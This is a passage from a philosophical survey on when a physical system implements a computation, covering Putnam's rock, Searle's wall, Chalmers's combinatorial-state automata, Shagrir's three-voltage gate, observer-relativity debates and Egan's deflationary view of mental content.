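| Rock's state | *s*₁ | *s*₂ | *s*₃ | *s*₄ | *s*₅ | *s*₆ | *s*₇ |
| Putnam's grouping | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| Another grouping | red | green | amber | red | green | amber | red |

The rock goes from *a* to *b* and back just as the rules require, so on the simple mapping account it implements the automaton. The same argument works for any automaton. For example, if we group the same seven collections as in the last row, the rock also implements a traffic light. Putnam keeps a real relation, one state leading to the next, and invents the states, whereas Newman invented relations to suit a pairing.

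Putnam also argued that being in *a* causes the rock to go into *b*. The laws of nature, together with the rock's total state at one moment and everything that reaches it from outside afterwards, determine how it changes over the whole period.

### A wall, a pail and a mind

Others had reached similar conclusions less formally. In 1978 the philosopher Ian Hinckfuss imagined a pail of water in the sun, with currents moving, bacteria breeding and molecules colliding. So much happens in the pail that some of it might, by chance, briefly follow the pattern of a human mind's program. John Searle wrote in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word-processing program, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program.

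Sprevak notes that a wall contains more than 10²⁵ atoms, but Searle did not show that any pattern among them matches WordStar, and a doubter may reasonably ask him to. Hinckfuss's example works only if the molecules in the pail happen to move in the right pattern. Putnam's argument is stronger because it gives a method for finding the pattern in any system that never repeats a state.

If the method works, and the right computation is enough for a mind, then a rock has every mind that a finite-state automaton could produce, all at once. Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* presents this combination as the main threat to computational views. We would have to accept an extreme *panpsychism*, on which everything has a mind, or deny that computing is enough for one. The more modest claim about explanation is also threatened. A psychologist who says that people can add because their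 brains implement an adding program would be citing something equally true of a rock.

### What the rock would have done

Chalmers rejects the argument, but he does not object that *a* and *b* are unnatural states. If having a mind is an objective matter, that objection works only if there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states, and he doubts that a suitable one exists. Sprevak agrees that grouping different physical states together is not in itself a problem. In a computer, for example, the physical state that counts as storing a particular value is often a group of different electrical conditions in different places.

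Chalmers replies that an automaton's rules cover more than what happens on one occasion. If a rule takes A to B, the system must go into B whenever it is in A, however it got there. Putnam's rock does not meet this condition. Had the sun been a centimetre further away, the rock might have left *a* for a total state that belongs to neither group. To argue that *a* caused *b*, Putnam assumes that we know everything that reaches the rock during the following minute. Chalmers objects that this is like fixing the rock's state for that minute in advance, so it doesn't show that *a* led to *b*.

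The rock also has nothing that corresponds to states the automaton never enters. Suppose we add two states, C and D, and rules that take C to D and D to A. A run that starts in A never reaches C or D, so Putnam's method assigns no physical states to them, and nothing about the rock makes it true that it would go from C to D. He has matched only a *trace*, the series of states in a single run. Similarly, a film of a chess game shows a series of legal moves, but it would show the same moves whatever the opponent did.

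Putnam anticipated one objection of this type, based on some philosophers' view that *a* causes *b* only if *b* would not have occurred without *a*. He replied that such claims rest on vague comparisons between possible worlds. Chalmers answers that he doesn't need them. He needs only regularities that, like the law of gravity, hold in all circumstances and not just between 12:00 and 12:07 on a particular day.

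### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then shows that a small change to the rock meets both of his own objections. Suppose the rock contains a clock, a part that reliably goes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, a part that stays wherever someone sets it. Most physical systems contain both, since even a mark on a rock can serve as a dial.

To implement the automaton with four states, we label each combination of clock and dial as follows.

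| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 | Clock at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B | A |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | A | B | A |

If the dial is at 1, the system runs through ABABA. If someone had set it to 2, the system would have gone from C to D and then to A. Wherever we start in the table, the next label is the one the rules require, and a passing lorry makes no difference because the clock is reliable. The only difficulty is at the end of each row, where the clock has no next state. Chalmers avoids this by supposing that the clock never runs out of states, which he thinks is probably true of some clock in most continuous systems.

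So every system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs. Chalmers accepts this and concludes that such automata are the wrong model of a mind, because they can only follow a fixed series of states until it starts to repeat. A wind-up toy that went through the same motions as a person would not be thinking. A person's life may take only one path, but she would have acted differently if her circumstances had been different.

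### Adding inputs

Automata with inputs, such as a turnstile, can branch. A clock and a dial can't implement a turnstile, because the clock advances in the same way whatever the input.

Putnam claimed that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton of this kind that has them, however the automaton works inside. He did not claim this of a rock, which lacks the right inputs and outputs. If he is right, functionalism turns into behaviourism, the view that to have a mind is just to be disposed to behave in certain ways.

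Putnam's method again covers only the inputs that actually arrive, but Chalmers again finds a repair. Suppose the system records each input, so that every possible series of inputs leaves it in a different state. We can then label each state with the one the automaton would have reached after the same inputs. For a turnstile that starts out locked, we label every record that ends in a coin "unlocked" and every other record "locked". If the system also has a dial to supply any automaton states that no series of inputs reaches, the labels follow the automaton's rules for all possible inputs.

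The result is hard to believe. Two machines might both receive numbers and always output zero, though one first works out whether each number is prime. If we give the simpler machine a dial and a record of its inputs, we can label its states so that it implements the other, although it never tests whether a number is prime. Similarly, Chalmers says, any two people who behave alike would have the same mental states so long as each carried a video camera and a dial.

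He adds a separate argument for the same conclusion. Any two automata with the same inputs and outputs implement a common, simpler automaton with those inputs and outputs. If extra internal structure makes no difference to the mind, two systems that behave alike have the same mental states, even without the cameras.

### States with many parts

Chalmers concludes that the states of these automata are too simple, because they have no parts. He replaces the automata with *combinatorial-state automata*, whose states are lists of values, [*S*¹, *S*², …, *S*ⁿ], with one value for each part. A rule for each part determines its next value from the present values of all the parts and any inputs. To implement the automaton, a physical system must have a separate component for each part, and its components must obey the rules for every combination of values, including combinations that never arise.

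Suppose, for example, that each of three lamps will be lit at the next step if exactly one of the other two is lit now. There are eight combinations of lit and unlit lamps. If we treat them as eight states without parts, a clock and a dial can implement the automaton as before.

But suppose we try to find the three lamps in a wall by choosing three regions and labelling each region's states "lit" or "unlit" to match one run of the lamps. At some step, region 1 goes from a state *p* to a state *q* while regions 2 and 3 are both labelled "unlit", so by the rule we must label *q* "unlit". If region 2 had been in one of its "lit" states instead, region 1 should have been lit next. But if region 1 isn't affected by the other two regions, it would still have gone into *q*, and we can't give *q* both labels.

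To avoid such clashes without copying the lamps, each region must go into a different state for every combination of states in all three regions, so in effect it must keep a complete record of the whole system. A region that starts with two possible states needs 8 after one step, 512 after two and about 134 million after three. Each new record contains all three regions' previous records, so its length triples at every step. After 100 steps it is 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times as long. If each atom in Searle's wall could store one symbol, the wall would run out of room after little more than fifty steps.

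An automaton complex enough to produce a mind would have far more than three parts, and its records would grow faster. Chalmers estimates that a fake implementation would fill the universe within a fraction of a second of brain activity. If a region saved space by recording only whether exactly one of its neighbours was lit, it would be responding to them as a lamp should, and the implementation would be genuine.

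The new automata also don't need inputs to escape Putnam's argument. Someone who is blind, deaf and paralysed can still have a mind because of the way the parts of her brain affect one another.

### What counts as a separate part

Chalmers concedes that a system with ever-growing records would satisfy his definition if it could exist, although it seems to lack the right causal structure. He suggests that we might require a uniform mechanism behind each rule, instead of a huge collection of unrelated ones, but leaves the details open. Such systems threaten the view that computing is enough for a mind in any possible world, but not the view that computations produce minds because of the laws of nature, since those laws probably exclude such systems.

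For parts to count as separate, Chalmers also requires them to occupy distinct regions of space. Otherwise we could define "lamp 1 is lit" as a group of total states of the whole system and do the same for the other lamps, and a clock and a dial would again be enough to implement the computation.

He admits that this may be too strict, because some computers move stored values from place to place while they work. Sprevak adds examples in which several parts share one place. Radio signals of different frequencies can occupy the same space, and some early computers stored data as pulses travelling through a tube of mercury, distinguished only by their timing.

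Sprevak also thinks the rule is not strict enough. He applies Putnam's construction separately to neighbouring regions of any open system and treats whatever happens at their borders as the signals they exchange. He concludes that the whole system implements the combinatorial automaton, and says it would not be hard to extend the result to what the system would have done in other circumstances. But the lamps suggest that this extension is hard. The labels clash when we ask what a region would have done with different neighbours, and if the borders carried enough information to prevent this, the records would grow as Chalmers describes. So Chalmers's defence against fakes that could really exist seems to survive this objection.

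Another of Sprevak's objections is harder to answer. Chalmers wants to derive the conditions for implementing any kind of computer from those for his own automata. But a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer, has a head that follows rules and a tape that stores symbols. Computer scientists care about this difference, and Sprevak thinks a physical Turing machine should have different kinds of component for the head and the tape. Chalmers's translation turns both into items in one long list. We could mark which items belong to the head, but other kinds of computer would need different marks, and the conditions for implementing each kind would then depend mostly on its marks.

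### Does the mapping do the computing?

The philosopher Jack Copeland gave another reply in 1996, arguing that Putnam and Searle put the computation in the wrong place. To find WordStar in a wall, we would first have to record the states of a real computer running it and then assign them to states of the wall, so all the computing would have happened outside the wall. Copeland proposed counting only labellings that we did not draw up after the event and that also hold for what the system would have done in other circumstances.

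Scheutz (1998), in *Do Walls Compute After All?*, claims that a labelling can meet both conditions and still apply to almost anything. His rule gives the system's first state the automaton's starting label. At each later step, it treats the condition of the system's boundary as the input, looks up the next state in the automaton's table, and gives that label to the system's next state. The rule doesn't need a recording of another computer, but anyone who applies it has to run the automaton to find each label, so the computing still happens in the labelling.

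Manheim (2024), in *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, develops this reply using the theory of computational complexity, which measures how much work a computation takes. He argues that a mapping shows that a system performs a computation only if the mapping is simple compared with the computation itself. We could pair the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with the successive steps of any program, but the pairing would just be a list of the steps, and the numbers would contribute nothing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had made a similar point about the claim that a waterfall plays chess. If working out the moves from the motion of the water is as hard as playing chess without it, the waterfall doesn't help to compute them.

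This standard correctly excludes the machine that always outputs zero, because to label its states as steps in a test for primes, we would have to test for primes ourselves. It would probably also exclude the system with ever-growing records, because we could label each record only by running the automaton from the beginning.

Someone commenting on Manheim's post objects that nobody has to construct the mapping. If going through the right states is enough for a mind, a system that does so has a mind before anyone works out the mapping, as a brain presumably does. We can answer that how much work a mapping would take is a fact about the mapping, whether or not anyone carries it out. A harder objection is that the amount of work depends on how we describe the physical states. Another commenter suspects that any convenient description will be one that suits a human reader. Manheim also claims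 that pairing numbers with the steps of any program would require knowing in advance whether the program ever stops. This seems mistaken, since we can pair each step with a number as it occurs.

### States that are never entered

Chalmers's answer depends on what a system would do in circumstances that may never arise. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that this cannot matter to conscious experience. He begins with Alan Turing's example of a wheel with three positions, which moves by one position every second unless a brake holds it still. If the brake can be on or off, the wheel's behaviour branches. But if we know that the brake will stay off for the next six seconds, the wheel goes through positions 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. A simple counter can match this sequence if we let the counts 1 and 4 stand for the first position, 2 and 5 for the second, and 3 and 6 for the third.

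Bishop then supposes that a program gives a robot, R₁, conscious experiences. The robot looks steadily at a red square and keeps reporting its colour. A second robot, R₂, gets the same series of computational states from an ordinary open system labelled in Putnam's way. Chalmers would accept that R₁ experiences red but not that R₂ does.

Since the input to R₁ never changes, its program always takes the same path. Bishop imagines removing the branches it doesn't take, one at a time, until the program runs straight through like clockwork. If R₁ sees a vivid red and the clockwork robot sees nothing, the experience must change at some step. But each step removes only code that the robot never runs, and Bishop finds it implausible that this could change what the robot experiences. He concludes that the clockwork robot sees red, that R₂ does too, and that every open system does if any computer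 does.

Chalmers objected that the clockwork robot, unlike R₁, is no longer sensitive to its input. Bishop replies that a fault could leave R₁'s stored image stuck on a red square. The robot would then report red whatever was in front of it, but it would be processing the same numbers as before, so its experience should not change. This reply is not enough, because a robot with a stuck image would still respond differently if the stored image changed. Chalmers likewise counts signals within the blind and deaf person's brain as the inputs.

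The argument from removing branches is stronger, but it doesn't extend to the rock. After the unused branches are removed, the robot's parts still drive one another along the remaining path, whereas in R₂ only our labels connect the open system's states with the program. Bishop treats the stripped-down robot and R₂ as copies because he thinks that only the series of computational states matters, which Chalmers denies.

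That still leaves a difficulty for anyone who thinks experience arises from computation, since it is strange that an experience would depend on abilities nobody is using. The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised the same problem in 1989, and Chalmers says it needs a thorough, separate treatment. The difficulty is less serious for other mental capacities. For example, whether someone can add depends on the answers she would give to other sums, even if nobody ever asks her.

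### The cost of each escape

Sprevak thinks a theory of implementation should be clear, should not imply that almost everything computes everything, and should explain computation without mentioning minds. He thinks it is fairly easy to meet any two of these demands but hard to meet all three. The simple mapping account is clear and doesn't mention minds, but a rock satisfies it. We could exclude the rock by counting only the mappings that suit our interests, but then computation would depend on minds and could not explain them. He regards Chalmers's theory as the best attempt so far. He accepts its requirement that the parts of a system be independent, but thinks nobody has explained independence both clearly and correctly.

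*Computational Implementation* (2016) offers another way to deny that the rock implements every computation, by treating implementation as a basic concept that we can clarify but not define in other terms. It argues that most philosophically interesting concepts, such as cause and knowledge, resist definition too. This leaves naturalists without an account of what makes a brain implement one program rather than another. Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, is willing to accept that every system, including the rock, implements every computation. On this view, implementation still wouldn't be trivial, because computational descriptions are relative and depend on context.

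Sprevak suspects that what makes parts independent has to do with what they represent. In the vole's brain, for example, states 1 and 2 might count as different computational states because they stand for different chambers. This would rule out Putnam's groupings, since nothing in a rock represents anything. But a theory that explains representation by computation would be circular if it used this answer. Shea's theory might avoid the circle, because it explains what the vole's states represent by what they cause, what they correlate with and how the vole finds its food.

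## Whether observers decide which computation a system performs

Chalmers's conditions exclude the rock, because its parts do not affect one another in the way a complicated program requires. But a device that meets the conditions can still fit more than one computation. Some philosophers conclude that what a system computes depends partly on whoever describes it. Others think that facts about the system itself determine what it computes.

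### One gate, two functions

Consider an electronic component with two input wires and one output wire, each of which can be at 0 or 5 volts. The output is at 5 volts only when both inputs are.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If 5 V means 1 | If 0 V means 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
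| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

If 5 volts means 1, the component computes AND, whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If 0 volts means 1, it computes OR, whose output is 1 when at least one input is 1. Nothing about the component makes either labelling the correct one. Bishop and Nasuto (2026) conclude in *From Maps to Metabolism* that what any system computes depends on a mapping that an observer supplies.

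This freedom is limited. There are 16 possible functions from two binary inputs to one output. If we can label each of the three wires separately, there are eight labellings, and the component computes a different function under each. None of the eight is XOR, whose output is 1 when the inputs differ. XOR outputs 1 in two rows of its table and 0 in the other two, whereas the component outputs 5 volts in one row and 0 volts in three, and relabelling can't change that split. With Putnam's method, by contrast, we could label a rock as any automaton.

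Some circuits even compute the same function after we swap the labels 0 and 1 throughout. For example, a circuit that adds three binary digits turns the inputs 1, 1, 0 into 10, which is two in binary. After the swap, we read the same input voltages as 0, 0, 1 and the output as 01, which is one. The circuit still adds, although every AND gate inside it has become an OR gate. Bishop and Nasuto accept that fewer readings fit a system as it gets more complex, but they hold that its computation remains relative to which voltage counts as true. This circuit, however, computes addition whichever voltage counts as true.

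### Searle on symbols and physics

In 1992 Searle argued that syntax is not intrinsic to physics, as Ma and Kanai (2026) recount in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*. A shell has the same mass whatever anyone thinks of it, but it is money only among people who accept it as money. Searle thought that being a 1 or a 0 is likewise *observer-relative*, meaning that it depends on how someone chooses to describe or label a thing. Schweizer (2019) writes in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* that Searle took this to refute the computational theory of mind, because he held that the aboutness of thought is intrinsic to minds and that a feature that depends on observers could not explain it.

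Searle is right about the labels, but swapping them may change nothing that a psychologist wants to explain. Suppose a cell in the vole's brain fires only when two others do, one of which responds to owl-like shapes and the other to movement. If firing counts as 1, the cell computes AND, firing when there is an owl-like shape and something is moving. If silence counts as 1, it computes OR, staying silent when there is no owl-like shape or nothing is moving. Both descriptions state the same fact about when the cell fires.

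### A gate with three voltages

Shagrir (2022) describes a harder case in *The Nature of Physical Computation*. His gate distinguishes low, medium and high voltages. Its output is high when both inputs are high, low when both are low, and medium otherwise. We can turn the three voltages into two digits by grouping medium with either low or high.

| Inputs, in either order | Output | If only high is 1 | If medium and high are 1 |
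|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| High, medium | Medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| High, low | Medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Medium, medium | Medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Medium, low | Medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The gate computes AND if only high voltage counts as 1, and OR if medium voltage does too. These two descriptions state different facts because they group the voltages differently.

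Shagrir adds another gate, whose output is high when exactly one input is high, low when both are low, and medium otherwise. If only high counts as 1, the two gates together add two binary digits. When both inputs are high, for example, the outputs are high and medium, or 10. If medium also counts as 1, the same outputs read 11, and the device is a pair of OR gates. Shagrir argues that we could use such gates to build a machine of any size that implements two different automata at once. Unlike Putnam, he relies on the same physical property, voltage, in both descriptions. The gates also respond correctly to every possible input, so Chalmers's conditions exclude neither description.

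### Function without content

Piccinini and other *mechanists* think that a system's function, meaning what it is supposed to do, determines what it computes. As Coelho Mollo sets out the view in *Against Computational Perspectivalism*, a physical system computes if it is a mechanism with the function of changing its vehicles according to a rule that depends only on how the vehicles can vary, not on what they are made of. A system that uses voltages and one that uses gear wheels could therefore perform the same computation. A rock computes nothing because computing is not its function. The view also allows for mistakes. If a fault makes a word processor show an "s" when someone presses the "a" key, it is still computing, but not the function it is supposed to compute.

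Ma and Kanai report that Piccinini treats the names "0" and "1" as arbitrary, but not the grouping of physical states into digits, which depends on how the mechanism processes them. On this view, we can treat the two-voltage gate as performing one computation with two names. We need more information to say what the three-voltage gate computes. Suppose an engineer connects its output to a motor that starts only at high voltage, because the motor should run only when both inputs are high. Then the gate's function is to compute AND. If the engineer had wanted the motor to start at medium voltage too, the gate's function would have been to compute OR.

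Bishop and Nasuto object that natural selection favours mechanisms for what they do, but the same evolved mechanism still supports several incompatible computational descriptions, as the AND/OR gate does. This is true of the labels, where it seems harmless, but it is less convincing about how the voltages are grouped. If medium voltage had never made an ancestor of the vole do anything, selection would not have favoured the gate for treating medium as 1. One part of the brain might respond only to high voltage and another to medium as well, but then the gate would have two functions, and we would not need an observer to explain why.

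### Whether content fixes computation

Shagrir instead argues from his gates that what a system's states represent determines, at least in part, which computation it performs. A system can implement several automata at once, but we often count only one of them as its computation and might count a different one in another setting, so something must determine which one counts.

An obvious objection is that electronic processes ignore meaning. A pocket calculator would run the same way if its digits stood for apples and oranges instead of numbers. Shagrir accepts this, but he distinguishes what drives a process from what makes it a process of a certain kind. Where a banknote was printed doesn't affect how it folds or burns, but it can determine whether the note is a forgery. Likewise, content doesn't affect the voltages, but it might determine whether medium voltages are grouped with low or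 with high ones. Replacing numbers with fruit doesn't change the grouping, so it doesn't change the computation.

Piccinini and Coelho Mollo, among others, have challenged the argument, and its last step seems the weakest. The motor determined how to group the voltages even though we said nothing about what they represent. Shagrir needs cases in which a system's surroundings and history don't determine the grouping and only content can. Otherwise, content may just accompany the facts that determine the grouping.

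If Shagrir is right, theories that explain content by computation face the same circularity problem as Sprevak's suggestion about independent parts. Suppose we ask why a cell in the vole's brain represents a moving owl, and a theorist answers that it computes AND from signals about shape and movement. We then ask why it counts as computing AND rather than some other function it also implements. The theorist answers by appealing to what the cell's states represent, which is what the computation was supposed to explain.

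Shagrir avoids the circle by denying that computation has to explain content. He sees little evidence that it plays this role, and thinks a naturalist can accept his view of computation anyway. Content could come first, as it does in Shea's theory, and help to determine what the brain computes. But in that case computation would explain only what a brain does with its contents, not why it has any. Mechanists can still treat computation as prior to content, so long as they can explain functions without mentioning content.

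### Computation relative to a purpose

Others accept that computation is relative but deny that this matters. Schweizer keeps the simple mapping account, so he allows that a bucket of water implements whatever program the brain does. But he rejects the claim that this would give the water a mind, noting that no other science makes a claim like it. Geologists, for instance, have no simple test that would qualify a lump of matter as a tectonic plate.

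He argues that a computational description has to fit what we want to explain. To describe a drinks machine as an automaton, we have to match the automaton's inputs with real coins, its outputs with real cans, and its internal states with the stages by which a coin releases a can. A computational theory of the brain has to do the same for speech and action. We can then use the theory to make predictions. If the mapping pairs the program's next formal state with a pattern of neural activity, that pattern should occur next. A bucket of water does nothing that we need such a theory to explain.

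Schweizer agrees with Searle that computation is not intrinsic to physical systems. He notes that if we swap the meanings of the marks "0" and "1", a machine that computed OR now computes AND, although its procedure is the same. He does not think this refutes the computational approach to psychology, because he also denies that having a mind is an intrinsic, all-or-nothing property. He thinks it comes in degrees and depends on a range of abilities. This view preserves computational psychology but gives up one of the main hopes for it, that computation would explain what makes something a mind.

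Curtis-Trudel's view is similar, but he thinks that whether a system implements a program is itself relative to a labelling scheme, which groups the system's physical states and assigns them values. He compares this with Gottlob Frege's observation that a pile of playing cards is 52 if we count cards but one if we count packs. This doesn't make counting trivial, because once we have decided what to count, we can get the number wrong. Similarly, once we have chosen a scheme, whether a circuit computes AND is a factual question. There can also be good reasons for choosing a particular scheme. Engineers build chips to settle at two voltages, so it makes sense to group the states around those. They could label either voltage 1, and some early computers used the opposite convention from today's.

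Coelho Mollo argues against the view that what a system computes depends on an explanatory perspective. A perspective can be *thin*, reflecting only one person's interests, as when someone chooses to see a lamp as computing a function whose output always equals its input. A *thick* perspective also involves the theories, methods and standards of a scientific community. He argues that every view of computation that relies on a perspective either is implausible or turns out not to need the perspective. The reason may be that if any interest will do, a lamp computes whenever someone chooses to see it that way. If we need good reasons instead, and those reasons are facts about how a brain works, then those facts might determine what the brain computes, whatever perspective scientists take.

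The dilemma seems less serious for Curtis-Trudel if he only wants to show that computational explanations have content and can fail. Someone may have good reasons to choose different schemes, just as she may have reasons to count packs and reasons to count cards. The dilemma is more serious if computation is to explain what thoughts are about. Voles were finding their way home before anyone had explanatory purposes. If their brain states represented chambers because of what their brains computed, the right scheme cannot have depended on a scientist's choice.

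### Lerchner's mapmaker

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) that computation depends on a conscious observer. The usual account of computation matches physical states with abstract ones. Lerchner argues that these abstract states are concepts, which exist only in someone who has formed them from experience, so the mapping is an association in that person's mind. He calls such a person a *mapmaker*, because "observer" suggests someone who merely looks at a map that already exists.

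Lerchner accepts that a transistor can settle at a stable voltage on its own, which he calls *discretization*. But he thinks only a mapmaker can assign such states to a finite set of symbols, which he calls *alphabetization*. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event, but it does not appear in the computation because somebody has decided to count both voltages as the same symbol. He also imagines a device that steps through a series of voltages. Depending on the key we use to read them, the same series could be a melody, the melody played backwards or a stream of share prices.

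Lerchner thinks computation depends on consciousness. On his account, physical processes give rise to consciousness, conscious beings form concepts, and only then can there be computation. The usual computational view has a different order, in which physical processes give rise to computation and computation gives rise to consciousness. Lerchner concludes that computation cannot explain consciousness, since it already requires someone who is conscious, and that no program, however complex, can make a machine conscious. A machine might still be conscious because of its physical make-up, which need not be biological.

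The argument relies mostly on Lerchner's claim that the abstract states are concepts in someone's mind. If they are, computation obviously needs a mind. But defenders of the simple mapping account take the abstract states to be mathematical, and have no reason to accept his claim. The example of 2.0 and 2.1 volts is also unconvincing. If both voltages keep the next transistor switched on, the circuit already responds to them in the same way, and nobody needs to decide that they are equivalent. Lerchner would reply that this is only discretization. But then his opponents could accept his use of the word "computation" and still say that consciousness depends on how the unlabelled states affect one another. He needs a separate argument that these effects depend on a mapmaker too.

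### Labels, boundaries and grain

Ma and Kanai make this reply in detail. They hold that if consciousness is computational, it must depend on a system's own organisation, which we can discover by changing one part and seeing how the others respond. They require a relevant property to survive any renaming of the system's states. "Computes AND" fails this test, but "goes to 5 volts only when both inputs are at 5 volts" passes. They also require the parts to constrain one another, as in a network that settles into stored patterns after a disturbance. A lookup table might produce the same outputs, but disturbing its internal states would not reveal the same dependence between parts.

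They think Lerchner runs together three sorts of choice.

| What we choose | Example | Whether the choice can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Reading a series of voltages as music or as share prices | No, since every labelling leaves the behaviour the same |
| Boundary, variables and interventions | Studying one group of cells or a whole brain area, by firing rates or by membrane voltages | Yes, if changing the variables does not have the predicted effects |
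| Grain, or level of detail | Treating three voltages as three states or as two | Yes, once we have fixed the other choices and a measure for comparing grains |

Ma and Kanai grant that labels depend on an interpreter. But they argue that once we have fixed the boundary, variables, interventions and measure, the system itself determines the grain, and different investigators should agree on it.

Shagrir's gate provides a test. Ma and Kanai mention *effective information* as one measure. Roughly, we set a system to each of its possible states equally often and calculate how many bits its state gives us about what happens next. By this measure, the best grain is the one with the highest score. For a gate whose output depends only on its inputs, the score is the average information in the output.

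If we treat the three voltages as three states, there are nine combinations of inputs. The output is high for one of them, low for one and medium for seven, which gives a score of 0.99 bits. If only high counts as 1, there are four combinations, of which one gives 1 and three give 0, so the score is

−¼ log₂ ¼ − ¾ log₂ ¾ ≈ 0.81 bits.

The score is the same if medium also counts as 1. The measure therefore favours the three-state description, under which the gate computes neither AND nor OR. We did not need an interpreter to get this answer, and renaming the voltages would not change it.

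Now suppose we draw the boundary around both the gate and a motor that starts only when the gate's output is high. With three input states, the motor starts for one combination in nine, and the score falls to 0.50 bits. If we group medium with low, the motor starts for one combination in four and the score is 0.81 bits, so the best description is AND. If the motor also started at medium voltage, the best description would be OR. So the system determines the grain only after we have chosen its boundary.

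Ma and Kanai admit that the choice of grain depends on these earlier choices, and that the choice of measure depends on what one takes consciousness to be. They answer that a bad boundary or set of variables leads to false predictions, whereas a label never does. This rules out some choices but not all. The gate responds to three voltages, and the gate and motor together respond to two, so both descriptions make true predictions.

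Observers still do not create what they find. Ma and Kanai point out that a heart is both a pump and a gland, and neither description is made up. Similarly, the person who draws the boundary chooses a question about the gate but not the answer. That is enough to answer Searle and Lerchner about whether organisation exists without observers, but a theory of consciousness needs more. Whether a creature is in pain cannot depend on which question somebody asks about it, so the system itself would have to determine the relevant boundary. Ma and Kanai say they offer no principle by which it does.

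A theory of content may be in a better position, because it can appeal to what the system has to do. If the vole must hide from owls to survive, that task gives us a reason to include the muscles that move it as well as the cell that triggers them. It is harder to see how a task could determine which processes are conscious.

### Programs that run on other programs

The distinction between a system's organisation and our description of it also matters to whether a computer simulation of a brain could be conscious. Some philosophers, whom Liu (2026) calls *implementationists*, say that even if consciousness is a matter of computation, the simulation might not be conscious, because the computer may only represent the brain's computations without implementing them. Liu reports an objection by Dung and Kersten (2025) that the implementationists' conditions cannot be general requirements for implementation.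 They argue that the conditions would rule out ordinary computers as implementing computations, while mainstream theories imply that ordinary computers do implement them.

Liu replies that the mainstream theories impose much the same conditions, because they too require objective physical processes with the right structure. A computer would meet these conditions at the level of its digital circuits, but perhaps not at the level of the brain model it runs. Computer scientists say that a machine implements both, but Liu thinks they use "implements" more loosely for the brain model.

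Ma and Kanai leave the question open. They think being digital neither prevents a system from having the relevant organisation nor guarantees it. They doubt that a standard chatbot has it from one session to the next, because its network states do not persist and any continuity usually comes from stored text, external memory or fixed weights. To decide whether a simulated brain has it, we would have to know whether changing one part of the machine affects the other parts as it would in the brain, at whatever level of detail matters to consciousness.

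## The view that content belongs to the explanation or does not exist

Most theorists treat indeterminacy of content as a problem to solve, but some think we should accept it. Suppose nothing about a frog settles whether its state means fly, food or small dark moving thing. Egan thinks scientists choose among these contents to suit what they want to explain. Searle thought that computation also depends on whoever describes the system, whereas Egan thinks the computation is real and only the content depends on the describer. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think the states of simple minds have no content at all.

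### A calculation and a gloss

Egan gives her fullest account in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), and one of her main examples is David Marr's theory of vision (1982). Marr proposed that an early stage of vision smooths the image on the retina, which removes noise, and then works out how light intensity changes across it. A simplified version leaves out the smoothing. At each point in a row, it adds the intensities on either side and subtracts twice the intensity at the point itself. Suppose the intensities are

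10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50.

The results for the four middle points are 0, 40, −40 and 0. The values switch from positive to negative where the dark part meets the bright part, so the brain could use this switch to find an edge.

Egan's *theory proper* specifies the mathematical function, the steps that compute it and the brain structures involved. It also includes general facts about the animal's surroundings, such as the fact that sharp changes in light intensity usually occur at the boundaries of objects. She thinks this is enough to explain how the animal sees where things are. A scientist may add that one of the structures represents an edge, but this is a *gloss*, an informal description that connects the calculation with the ability we wanted to explain. The gloss also lets us count some activations of the structure as accurate and others as mistakes, such as those caused by a shadow.

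The calculation isn't defined in terms of light, and an ear could perform it on sounds. Egan therefore denies that a state's content is essential to it. She accepts that the inputs and outputs have *mathematical content*, because we can map them to numbers, but she compares this mapping to measurement. If a bag weighs seven kilograms, the number seven locates its weight on a scale, and the bag has no deeper relation to the number.

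Scientists are still limited in what content they can ascribe. For example, Egan says nobody could justifiably claim that a system represents share prices unless its states followed the market. The facts about a frog narrow the possible contents to a few, and scientists choose among these according to their purpose. Someone studying the frog's place in its habitat might choose "fly", someone studying its survival "food", and someone studying how its visual system works "small dark moving thing". These scientists need not disagree about the frog. But a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake if the content is "fly" or "food", and not if it is "small dark moving thing". So on Egan's view, whether the frog has made a mistake depends partly on what we are trying to explain.

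She takes the same view of place cells. She says the achievement was discovering what the cells respond to and how they affect behaviour, and that calling them representations adds nothing of theoretical importance. For example, when light made Robinson and colleagues' mice lick too early, we could say that the mice took themselves to be in the reward zone, or just that the light activated cells that normally fire there and lead to licking.

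### Interests or causes

Egan thinks Shea's theory needs a scientist's purposes too. In *Content is pragmatic* (2020), she considers his claim that the frog's state represents a nutritious flying object. Shea prefers this content because being small and dark explains the frog's success only through its link with being nutritious. Egan objects that explanations in either set of terms cite real correlations, and that the preference for the simpler one comes from us.

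Shea answers with the example of a place cell that fires when a rat is at a certain spot, which happens to have a black dot on the floor. The rat sets off from there, reaches food, and so learns to do the same again. It reached the food because of where it started, not because of the dot. Similarly, an object's volume may correlate with its mass, but its mass is what tips the scales.

Shea seems right about this. If we rubbed out the dot, the same route would still lead to the food, no matter who was asking. But his answer assumes that content depends on what causes success, and Neander's did not. Her question about what the frog's senses respond to also has a definite answer, so the word "represents" may just be ambiguous. That is a weaker conclusion than saying that content depends on our interests.

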